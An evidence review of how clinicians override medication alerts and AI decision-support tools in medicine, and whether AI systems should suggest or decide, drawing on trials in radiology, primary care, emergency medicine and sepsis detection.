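In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of an alert that Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop". The alert blocked orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed, unless the clinician confirmed the need for both drugs by a deliberately inconvenient method. This combination was a sensible choice for a strong alert, since Strom considered it one of the very few drug interactions shown to matter.

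The trial ran at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007 and included nearly 2,000 clinicians. Half received the new alert when they tried to prescribe the second drug. They could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. The other half received no on-screen alert, but a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, as was already normal practice.

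The alert had a large effect on prescribing. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the comparison group that would have triggered the alert. But Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, report that the effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined. Although the alert was hard to dismiss, it seems to have become less effective as clinicians got used to it.

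It also stopped some patients from getting drugs they needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. These were four of the 52 patients whose prescriptions triggered an alert. The measure of success couldn't detect this problem because it also counted giving up on a necessary drug as a success.

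The university's ethics board ended the trial early because of these delays. Beforehand, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding the alert from the comparison group was ethical.

The result is a good reason to be careful with hard stops, but it doesn't show that this one did more harm than good. A review of the four patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Strom and Schinnar say the balance between benefits and harms is unclear, because nobody had checked the records of patients who received both drugs to see whether the interaction had harmed them. Delays are easy to find in patients' records, but bleeds that the alert prevented don't appear there. To weigh the benefits against the harms, researchers would have had to compare bleeding and clotting in both groups, probably with far more patients.

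A later review by a Yale team covered 32 articles on hard stops. Hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them directly, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. None of the studies compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, so the main question from Philadelphia remained open.

The Yale team also found that people look for ways around hard stops. In one study, a hard stop required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, so some stopped using the template. In another, researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to avoid triggering the alert. If so, a hard stop may be worse than a soft one, because a false weight or diagnosis could mislead the next person to treat the patient, while dismissing a soft alert leaves a record of the override.

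It is also unclear how much patients benefit when clinicians follow more alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Only about ten measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, but most of the 69 studies had weak designs.

*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) was more selective and included only eight studies, with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a moderate harm. Because alerts in general have not been shown to help patients much, a hospital needs good evidence about a particular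 alert before it stops doctors from dismissing it.

### When a physician reviews the software's advice

People override software much less often when they see only cases that someone has already picked out for a second opinion. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety of an Emergency* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) examined a nurse phone line in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Nurses used rule-based software to decide how urgently patients who called needed care, and could then ask an emergency physician to review the software's advice. The nurses' managers encouraged this mainly when the software recommended immediate care.

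Between October 2020 and July 2024, physicians gave a recorded recommendation on 15,196 calls. They agreed with the software in 56.0%, lowered the urgency in 34.0% and raised it in 10.0%. The software is cautious by design, so it makes sense that physicians lowered the urgency more often than they raised it. Lowering it is also the riskier override, like removing a patient from the ward's review list.

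Of the 5,164 patients whose urgency the physicians lowered, 32.1% still went to an emergency department within 72 hours. Most of them then went home, but hospitals admitted, observed or transferred about 130, or 2.5% of the whole group. Hospitals did the same for about 100, or 7%, of the 1,517 patients whose urgency the physicians raised. This gap suggests that the physicians could tell to some extent who was sicker, but they had also told the second group to seek care sooner, and people who go to hospital are more likely to be admitted. Among patients who went to an emergency department, the difference was much smaller, at about 8% of the first group and 9% of the second.

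These figures aren't enough to show whether the overrides were safe. Fogelson and colleagues didn't measure deaths, intensive care admissions or missed diagnoses, and they couldn't see visits to hospitals outside the health system. They also didn't compare these callers with similar people who followed the software's advice without a physician's review.

Physicians may have changed some of the software's advice even though they thought it was medically right. For example, if the software advised a caller to see someone within four hours and the local clinic was about to close, the physician had to send the caller to an emergency department or let them wait longer. In the study, either choice would have counted as a disagreement with the software.

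## What clinicians do when they disagree with an AI recommendation

There is less evidence about how clinicians override machine-learning tools than about how they override medication alerts. The evidence on machine-learning tools concerns how often clinicians override them, whether they are right to, and whether they keep using them.

### When the first diagnosis differs from the AI's

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. They mainly had to decide whether each ear had a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later the doctors saw the same photographs in a different order, with an AI's answer beside each one. The AI's answer was correct for 95 of the 100.

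In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's answer. The second time, doctors accepted the AI's answer in 395 of those cases and were right in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 31.7%.

| | First diagnosis differed from the AI's | Accepted the AI's answer | Right after accepting | Right after rejecting | AI right in the rejected cases |
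|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (3) | 76 | 66% | 48 of 50 | 11 of 26 | 13–14 of 26 |
| Senior residents (5) | 187 | 84% | 152 of 157 | 14 of 30 | 10–16 of 30 |
| Junior residents (5) | 236 | 80% | 179 of 188 | 8 of 48 | 34–40 of 48 |
| All | 499 | 79% | 379 of 395 | 33 of 104 | 64–69 of 104 |

Yi and colleagues don't report the last column, but their other figures give a range for it. The AI was wrong about five photographs, so the 13 doctors saw 65 wrong answers in total. They accepted 16 of these after first disagreeing. In another 9 to 14 cases, the doctor had originally made the same mistake as the AI. That leaves 35 to 40 wrong answers among the 104 rejections, so the AI was right in the other 64 to 69.

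Of the AI answers they had first disagreed with, the doctors rejected about 70% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. They distinguished wrong answers from right ones fairly well, but the AI made so few mistakes that most of the answers they rejected were right.

Nearly all the harm from rejecting the AI came from the junior residents. They were right 8 times when they rejected it, and would have been right at least 34 times if they had followed it. The professors would have gained only two or three right answers by following the AI, and the senior residents might have gained or lost a few. With three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents, these differences could easily reflect the individuals rather than their seniority.

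The count of 104 also leaves out some overrides. In 33 assessments, a doctor first gave the same correct answer as the AI, then gave a wrong one three months later with the correct answer on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation in how a person reads the same image twice, which is probably right, but the effect on a patient would be the same as if the doctor had rejected the AI on purpose. All three groups ended up less accurate than the AI alone, at 90% for the professors, 94% for the senior residents and 87% for the junior ones.

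The test favored the AI, however. An answer counted as correct if it matched the label that two ear specialists had independently given the photograph. The researchers threw out every photograph on which the two disagreed, though an experienced doctor's dissent might have been most valuable on those. The same two specialists had also labelled the photographs used to train the AI. The doctors had no patient to examine, and they typically spent three seconds on each image.

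Doctors also deferred to the AI in a different kind of test. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain, and let them revise their answers after advice from GPT-4. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Much of the gain came from one question, which only 12% had answered correctly at first. Most had chosen a stress test within a few days when they should have sent the patient to the emergency department.

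When the researchers put the same case to ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. A doctor who had mistakenly chosen that test would then have seen the AI agree, and the mistake would have gone uncorrected. So being willing to accept the AI's advice, which improved decisions in one year, could have no effect or do harm after a software update.

### Overrides in working clinics

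In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of an AI used at 12 of the programme's sites. The radiologist reads the images first. If they see nothing suspicious but the AI rates the images highly suspicious, a warning appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist accepts or declines it.

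At least one radiologist used the AI to read the mammograms of each of 260,739 women. Radiologists saw this warning 2,233 times and declined it 1,156 times (52%). The 1,077 warnings they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with a warning, compared with 16 seconds for those the AI had tagged as normal, so radiologists don't seem to have dismissed the warnings without reading them, the way many doctors dismiss medication alerts.

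Nobody knows yet how many of the declined warnings were right. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look at what happened to the women over two to three years, but the results may not show whether declining the warnings was a mistake. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, and some of these would never have caused harm. A radiologist who declined a warning about one of these may have spared the woman unnecessary treatment.

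There were overrides in the other direction as well. The AI tagged 154,891 of these women's examinations as normal, and radiologists sent 8,032 of them to the consensus conference anyway. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls for each cancer found. For the accepted warnings the figure was fewer than three. Whether the 20 cancers justify almost 1,900 fruitless recalls depends on how heavily one weighs a missed cancer against a frightening false alarm. (Some of these weren't overrides in the strict sense, since the second radiologist often read without the AI and never saw the tag.)

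Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, after statistical adjustment. The study wasn't randomised, and at least one author is affiliated with Vara, the AI's maker. It is still good evidence that a tool can help even when its users reject half of its warnings.

Clinicians in Kenya rejected advice less often, but more of their departures from it look like mistakes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, worked with or without a tool called AI Consult. It uses GPT-4o to check what the officer types during the visit, and shows green, yellow or red depending on how serious any problem is. Officers could ignore it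 without giving a reason.

Family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officer's choice justified in only 284 cases.

Those figures imply that most departures from the advice were unjustified. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and departed from it at least partly in 805, and the reviewers found 716 choices unjustified. Even if those 716 included all 195 cases of full compliance, which is very unlikely when nearly all the advice was sound, 521 of the 805 departures (65%) would be unjustified. The true share could be as high as 89%. But some officers may have had reasons they didn't write down. The tool also works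 only from what the officer has typed, so it can raise an alert about something the officer has done but not yet recorded.

The trial can't show whether these unjustified choices harmed patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but not by enough to rule out chance. Most patients in primary care get better whatever the officer does, so even a trial of more than 9,000 people had few failures to compare. Officers with the tool were also free to ignore it, so nobody knows how patients would have fared if officers had followed it more closely.

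The tool did improve the reviewers' ratings of the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. An earlier study that Penda ran with OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), linked a nearly identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors over about 40,000 visits. These improvements have not yet led to a measurable benefit for patients.

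Hospitals have more experience with machine-learning alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, than for any other condition. One system, TREWS, produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital encounters. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, even though only 38% of the evaluated alerts were for patients with confirmed sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a different product, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2023.

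Ignoring the Epic alerts may have been reasonable. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in an independent validation elsewhere, only 12% of alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

The same review reports that deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours. This gap may reflect differences between the patients rather than the effect of overriding alerts, because clinicians chose which alerts to act on quickly. The patients they hesitated over may have had several illnesses at once, for example, or symptoms that didn't look like sepsis. TREWS also learns from what clinicians do, so if they dismiss correct alerts, it could learn from those mistakes.

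There is much less published evidence on overrides in emergency departments. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that only 8 of 20 studies had evaluated a tool in live or prospective use, most of them at a single hospital. It lists benefits including faster treatment of heart attacks and detection of more hepatitis C cases. These results don't show how often triage nurses rejected the AI's advice or what happened to the patients afterwards. The best triage figures still come from physicians who reviewed rule-based software used on a nurse phone line.

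### When clinicians stop using the tool

A clinician who stops opening a tool overrides all its future advice, right or wrong. This is easy to miss because the log shows no override.

The TRICORDER trial shows that clinicians' discretion can cancel out an AI tool's effect. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive AI stethoscopes and 109 to carry on as usual. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, then gives a yes or no for each of three heart conditions. Under the protocol, clinicians used it at their own discretion.

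Clinicians didn't use the AI stethoscopes much. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, in practices with more than 700,000 registered patients. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscopes or used them infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). The practices with stethoscopes diagnosed heart failure at a rate 6% lower than those without. This difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error excludes an increase of more than about 2%.

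The researchers think doctors gave up the AI stethoscope because it fitted poorly into their working day. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an account from Imperial College London, Kelshiker explains that the device added extra steps and didn't connect well with the practices' record systems. The team also notes that patients examined with it were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients who weren't. On that view, the device works and doctors lost a real benefit when they stopped using it.

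That may be true, but the second comparison isn't randomised. As the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), it covers only about half of the patients examined with the device, because the researchers couldn't link the records of the rest. It compares them with selected patients who had seen a doctor face to face, but whose doctor may not have listened to their heart. A doctor who uses a stethoscope usually has some reason to suspect a heart problem, so one would expect more diagnoses among the patients examined with the device even if the AI added nothing.

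Doctors probably gave up on the stethoscope more because of the effort it took than because of its false alarms. Two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it, but TREWS had a similar share of false alarms and clinicians kept evaluating its alerts. TREWS raises an alert automatically from data already in the record, whereas a GP has to pick up the stethoscope and then deal with a result outside the usual software. AI Consult also runs automatically, so Penda's officers could disregard its advice but couldn't avoid it just by being busy.

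*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial in Israel of SHAKED, a tool that uses several large language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool, and doctors had to open it to see its suggestions. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the trial. The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

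With that hourly decline, a doctor who opened the tool for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 39% after four hours and 14% after eight. The 70% starting figure is invented, but the pattern is worrying because doctors may need a second opinion most when they are tired.

Yesil attributes the falling use to fatigue, which fits the decline within each shift. Fatigue doesn't explain the decline over four weeks, since doctors presumably started the last week's shifts as fresh as the first week's. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that the tool seldom told them anything new, so even appropriate output wasn't worth the time it took to read. They continued to favour the tool for radiology consultations, where the odds of use were about three times as high, so they seem to have been choosing where it was worth the effort.

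The trial found no clear benefit from the software that doctors would have lost by closing it. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and a 9-minute reduction in the time for consultations could have been due to chance. In July, Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) had reported better results from the system's developers, with admissions an hour faster and waits for specialists 25 minutes shorter. The two accounts cover somewhat different measures, but the trial deserves more weight because it had a comparison unit.

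Clinicians can also stop using a tool for individual patients. Some radiologists in PRAIM read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI's viewer, which let them get through these quickly, then switched to their usual software for everything else. They switched because the usual software could enlarge all four images at once and made it easier to share markings with colleagues at the consensus conference. But the warning couldn't appear in that software, so these radiologists were working without the AI on the cases where it was most likely to disagree with them.

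### What a hospital would have to log

Few hospitals publish enough to show whether their clinicians' overrides help. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, cites a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors during development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review, so its choice of studies is hard to check. The headline also claims too much, because a hospital may have oversight that its researchers didn't write about. Still, a hospital without formal oversight has nobody whose job is to notice when doctors begin to reject good advice or accept bad advice.

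The log has to record which outputs clinicians saw, as well as which ones they overrode. In PRAIM, the AI rated 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for a warning, but radiologists saw only 2,233 warnings, because in the other cases they had already found the examination suspicious or were using different software. They accepted 1,077 warnings, which is 48% of those they saw, but a hospital that didn't record which warnings were seen would calculate 27%. The log should also include recommendations that the software withholds. The urgent-care system in *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025) withholds recommendations when its confidence is low, and doctors would probably reject these most often.

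If the log also holds the answer a clinician gave before seeing the AI's, the hospital can distinguish a doctor who already agreed with the AI from one who changed their answer to match it. The log needs to separate partial rejections from complete ones, because Penda's officers overrode 23% of red alerts if only complete rejections count, and 80% if partial ones do too. Each entry also needs the software version, because an updated model may give different advice on the same case, and PRAIM's AI models changed three times during the study.

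None of this shows who was right. To find out, the hospital needs people who didn't treat the patients to review a random sample of cases, including ones where the clinician accepted the advice and ones where the AI raised no concern. Penda's review of 1,000 red alerts is a good model for part of this, but it couldn't reveal problems the tool had missed. Ideally the reviewers would decide what should have been done before learning what the AI or the clinician had chosen, because a confident explanation from the AI might sway them too.

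The hardest thing to learn is what would have happened if the clinician had done the opposite, because a patient's record contains only the result of the decision the clinician made. Sometimes a hospital can estimate this by checking a random sample of rejected outputs. Suppose a screening programme offered an extra examination to 200 of the 1,156 women whose warnings radiologists declined, and found cancer in four. That would suggest about 23 missed cancers in the whole group. The programme could then weigh these against the needless tests that the other women avoided.

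Even this estimate would be rough, because with four cancers in a sample of 200, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 58. Collecting PRAIM's declined warnings took 12 sites and 19 months, so a single hospital would have to pool its records with other hospitals, and all of them would have to define an override the same way.

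## What changes when the AI suggests instead of deciding

Most of the clinicians in these studies could reject the AI's advice by doing nothing, whereas in decision mode the AI's decision takes effect unless the clinician intervenes. An inattentive clinician therefore harms different patients in the two modes, and a hospital that switches its model from deciding to suggesting may replace one kind of error with a worse one.

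### What silence does in each mode

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients in a month, and 100 of them need a review. It flags 150 patients, of whom 80 need a review and 70 don't, and it misses the other 20 who need one. The doctor has time to open only one flag in five, chosen at random, but judges each of those correctly.

In decision mode, the doctor opens 30 flags and cancels the 14 needless reviews. The other 136 reviews go ahead, including 56 that nobody needed. In suggestion mode, the doctor opens the same 30 flags and orders the 16 reviews that patients need. The patients behind the 120 unopened flags get no review, although 64 of them needed one.

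| | Needless reviews | Patients who need a review but don't get one |
|---|---|---|
| Decision mode | 56 | 20 |
| Suggestion mode | 0 | 84 |

The model and the doctor are the same in both rows. The 20 patients the model didn't flag miss their reviews in both modes, because neither prompts anyone to look at them.

The better mode depends on how often the flags are right and how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the share of unopened flags that are right, *M* the harm of missing a needed review and *N* the harm of a needless one. Decision mode does less harm when

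*p*·*M* > (1 − *p*)·*N*

Here *p* is 53%, so decision mode is better if missing a needed review is at least 0.9 times as bad as doing a needless one, which it surely is. If only 12% of flags were right, as in the independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, missing a needed review would have to be more than seven times as bad as doing a needless one. If the model ordered a dangerous drug instead of a review, suggestion mode could be safer even with fairly accurate flags.

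The formula doesn't include the share of flags the doctor opens. A doctor who opened four in five would make far fewer errors in both modes, but the same mode would still be better. Real doctors probably don't choose which flags to open at random, though. If they open the most worrying ones first, the unopened ones are less likely to be right, which makes suggestion mode safer than it looks in the table.

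### When suggestion mode turns back into decision mode

Suppose instead that the doctor clicks "order review" on 147 of the 150 flags without reading them. The hospital books almost the same reviews as it would if the AI decided and nobody checked. The main differences are that the doctor has to click and that the records show a person making every decision, which could matter a great deal if a patient sues.

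As with medication alerts, a hospital can't detect this from the acceptance rate alone, because a careful doctor also accepts nearly every suggestion if the model is usually right.

Reading the output doesn't guarantee an independent decision either, as the automation bias trials showed. A person's control in suggestion mode depends on how their answers change when the AI is wrong.

### AI alone, people alone, and people with suggestions

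People advised by an AI usually do better than people alone, but they rarely outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, which is the synergy that supporters of suggestion mode hope for. This finding comes from a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites it, and Emanuel and his co-authors relied on the same experiments in *JAMA*.

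*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a late-2023 experiment in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

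The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they used a prompt they had refined and gave it the full text of each case. The physicians typed whatever they liked, so some of them may never have received the answer that scored 92%. The trial therefore doesn't show that the physicians kept overruling good advice. The result for GPT-4 alone also rests on only three runs through the six cases.

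A follow-up trial suggests that the way physicians received the advice was a large part of the problem. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physician and the AI each assessed the case. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

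Physicians who saw the AI's assessment before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's assessment and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on the measure, but didn't do significantly better than the physicians who used it. Since the AI alone had done about as well in the earlier trial, the improvement probably came from the new arrangement rather than a better model.

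The advice helped overall, but it also made some answers worse. Among the physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's assessment and fell in 12.

The AI's second opinion also seems to have been influenced by the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the AI answer before it receives the physician's view, even if the physician sees the AI's answer later.

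### Keeping the doctor and the AI apart

In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) tested a more drastic way of keeping opinions independent, which they call displacement. A doctor reads a scan without seeing the AI's answer. If the doctor and the AI agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second doctor reads the scan, and the majority answer is final. The doctors don't talk to each other, and the first never learns that the AI disagreed.

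The team ran four studies, each in a different area of medicine. Displacement was most accurate in three of them, at 87% for MRI scans, 89% for X-rays and 85% for endoscopy. The usual arrangement, in which the doctor sees the AI's advice alongside the case, was most accurate only for electrocardiograms, at 82%.

Some arithmetic shows why this can work. Suppose each doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, on a question with two possible answers, and they all make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if both doctors are, or if exactly one doctor is and the AI agrees with that doctor:

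0.8 × 0.8 + 0.85 × (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 91%

That is better than the AI or either doctor alone. The second doctor would have to read only about 29% of the scans, since the first doctor and the AI would agree on the rest.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. The Spanish family doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its suggestion. The comparison also slightly favours displacement, which can use two doctors where the usual arrangement uses one, and the extra doctor may account for some of the improvement.

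Displacement doesn't fully fit either mode. The AI can't decide anything alone, but its vote counts, and neither doctor can overrule it alone. The first doctor also can't defer to the AI, which removes the main way suggestion mode turns back into decision mode. But that doctor also can't learn from the AI or notice when it has picked up something they missed.

### The case for letting the AI decide

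On these written cases, physicians with an AI's suggestions have at best roughly matched the AI alone. If that holds in real hospitals, waiting for a physician's approval adds delay and cost without improving the diagnosis. A correct output also can't help the patient if the physician is too busy to read it.

Microsoft's work on a system called MAI-DxO answers much of what used to be an obvious objection, that the AI had the easy part of the job because someone else had already examined the patient, chosen the right tests and typed up the results. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a test that turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the details of each case and reveals them only on request. The physician or AI making the diagnosis has to choose the questions and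 tests and decide when to stop.

MAI-DxO makes a language model act as a panel of doctors working on a case together. It asks about the patient's history, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* explains that it also checks its own reasoning and the cost of the next step before going further.

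Microsoft published the latest results in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases, while physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These figures come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, reports that an older OpenAI model also did better than physicians at emergency room diagnosis.

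A gap this large makes it hard for a physician's override to help. Suppose physicians reviewed MAI-DxO's diagnoses with the same catch rate and needless override rate as the intensive care doctors, and were right 36% of the time when they replaced a wrong diagnosis. By the earlier formula, their review would help only if a missed error did at least 4.7 times as much harm as a needless override. On the emergency cases, with replacements right 47% of the time, the threshold would be about 3 times. Physicians would probably do worse than this, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for them too.

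### What the simulated cases leave out

The usual reply is that a simulated case lacks what a clinician learns at the bedside. The Gatekeeper answers questions, but a ward doctor can notice without asking that a patient is quieter than the day before. A patient may also describe their drinking differently once their family has left the room, and a published case summary can't reproduce that conversation.

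The comparison also put the physicians at a disadvantage. They worked alone, whereas in a hospital they could ask a specialist about a difficult case. They scored 36% on cases that a journal chose for being difficult, which is weak evidence of how they would do with ordinary patients, many of whom have nothing seriously wrong. The emergency cases are a fairer test in that respect, and the AI still scored 33 points higher on them.

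*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects more generally that AI learns from populations and works reliably only on common conditions, so clinical judgement has to bridge the gap to the individual patient. The claim about common conditions is hard to reconcile with a score of 83% on very unusual ones. AI does learn from populations, but doctors also learn from previous patients and can't be certain about the next one either.

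The bedside argument is stronger. It shows that someone needs to observe the patient, but not necessarily that the observer should make the final decision. A doctor who notices that a patient has become quiet could tell the AI and let it reconsider. Override is still valuable if the doctor can't put the observation into words or the AI gives it too little weight, but nobody knows how often either happens.

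Diagnosing a disease is also very different from treating a patient. EconoTimes points out that the simulation didn't establish the quality of treatment or what would happen to patients. Two people with the same cancer may reasonably want different treatments, so a correct diagnosis doesn't settle how to treat them.

Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with it and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The test should show how much the simulation left out. For now, the evidence justifies asking an AI like this for an opinion on a difficult case, but not letting it start treatment by itself.

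### Letting the AI decide only some cases

A hospital can mix the two modes, letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sending the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recommend this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), based on an experiment in which people checked facts with an AI's help. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident was useful, but showing people its predictions for the remaining cases added almost nothing.

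Here is an invented example of how the division could help. An AI handles 1,000 cases. It is confident about 700 and right in 97% of them, and it is unsure about the other 300 and right in 65%. Doctors are right in 85% of the first group and 80% of the second.

| Who decides | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Doctors decide everything | 835 |
| The AI decides everything | 874 |
| The AI decides the confident cases, doctors the rest | 919 |

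Dividing the cases beats both alternatives, even though nobody has to spot an error or overrule anyone. But this depends on the doctors doing better than the AI on the cases they receive. If those cases are hard for everyone and doctors get only 60% of them right, the total falls to 859, which is worse than letting the AI decide everything. A hospital should therefore give its doctors the cases they handle better than the AI, which may not be the ones where the AI is unsure.

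The AI's confidence also has to be reliable. In the example, the AI is wrong in 21 of the confident cases, and no doctor sees them. The number could be much higher for patients unlike those in its training data. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that classifiers for bone X-rays can fail badly on children's wrists because growing bones look different. It suggests using a separate algorithm to flag patients who are unlike the training population. A hospital could also send doctors a random sample of the confident cases, which would take some of their time but would reveal when the AI had started making confident mistakes.

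The doctors also now see only difficult cases and, according to the same paper, may lose skills they no longer practise. If so, the 80% in the example would fall over the years, and the division that looked best at the start might stop being best. This risk is plausible, but the paper gives only arguments for it and no measurements.

Dividing cases also depends on a person being ready to take the ones the AI passes on. A scan can usually wait an hour for a radiologist, but when an insulin pump leaves automatic mode during the night, the person who has to take over may be asleep.

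### Hiding the predictions that are probably wrong

Another option is to leave every decision with the doctor but show only the AI's more reliable predictions. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using emergency department records from two US hospital systems. One model predicted which patients would die or need intensive care, and another predicted who would return within 30 days of going home. A separate "auditor" model flagged predictions it estimated were likely to be wrong or very uncertain, and the system hid them.

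The researchers used rules to simulate how clinicians would have responded to the AI, starting from decisions recorded at the time, so no real clinicians took part. The simulated clinicians always accepted a prediction about a patient who was elderly, took many drugs, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For everyone else, they accepted it 20% of the time. The researchers had them change their minds only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had, because earlier research suggested that clinicians are reluctant to dismiss a warning.

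When the AI was better than the clinicians, the combination with hidden predictions did better than the clinicians alone and was no less fair to patients of different races, ages and sexes. When the clinicians were better than the AI, their decisions alone were at least as fair as the combination. These results are promising, but comparing the combination with clinicians alone can't show that hiding predictions helped, since a good AI might have improved the clinicians' decisions even if they had seen all its predictions.

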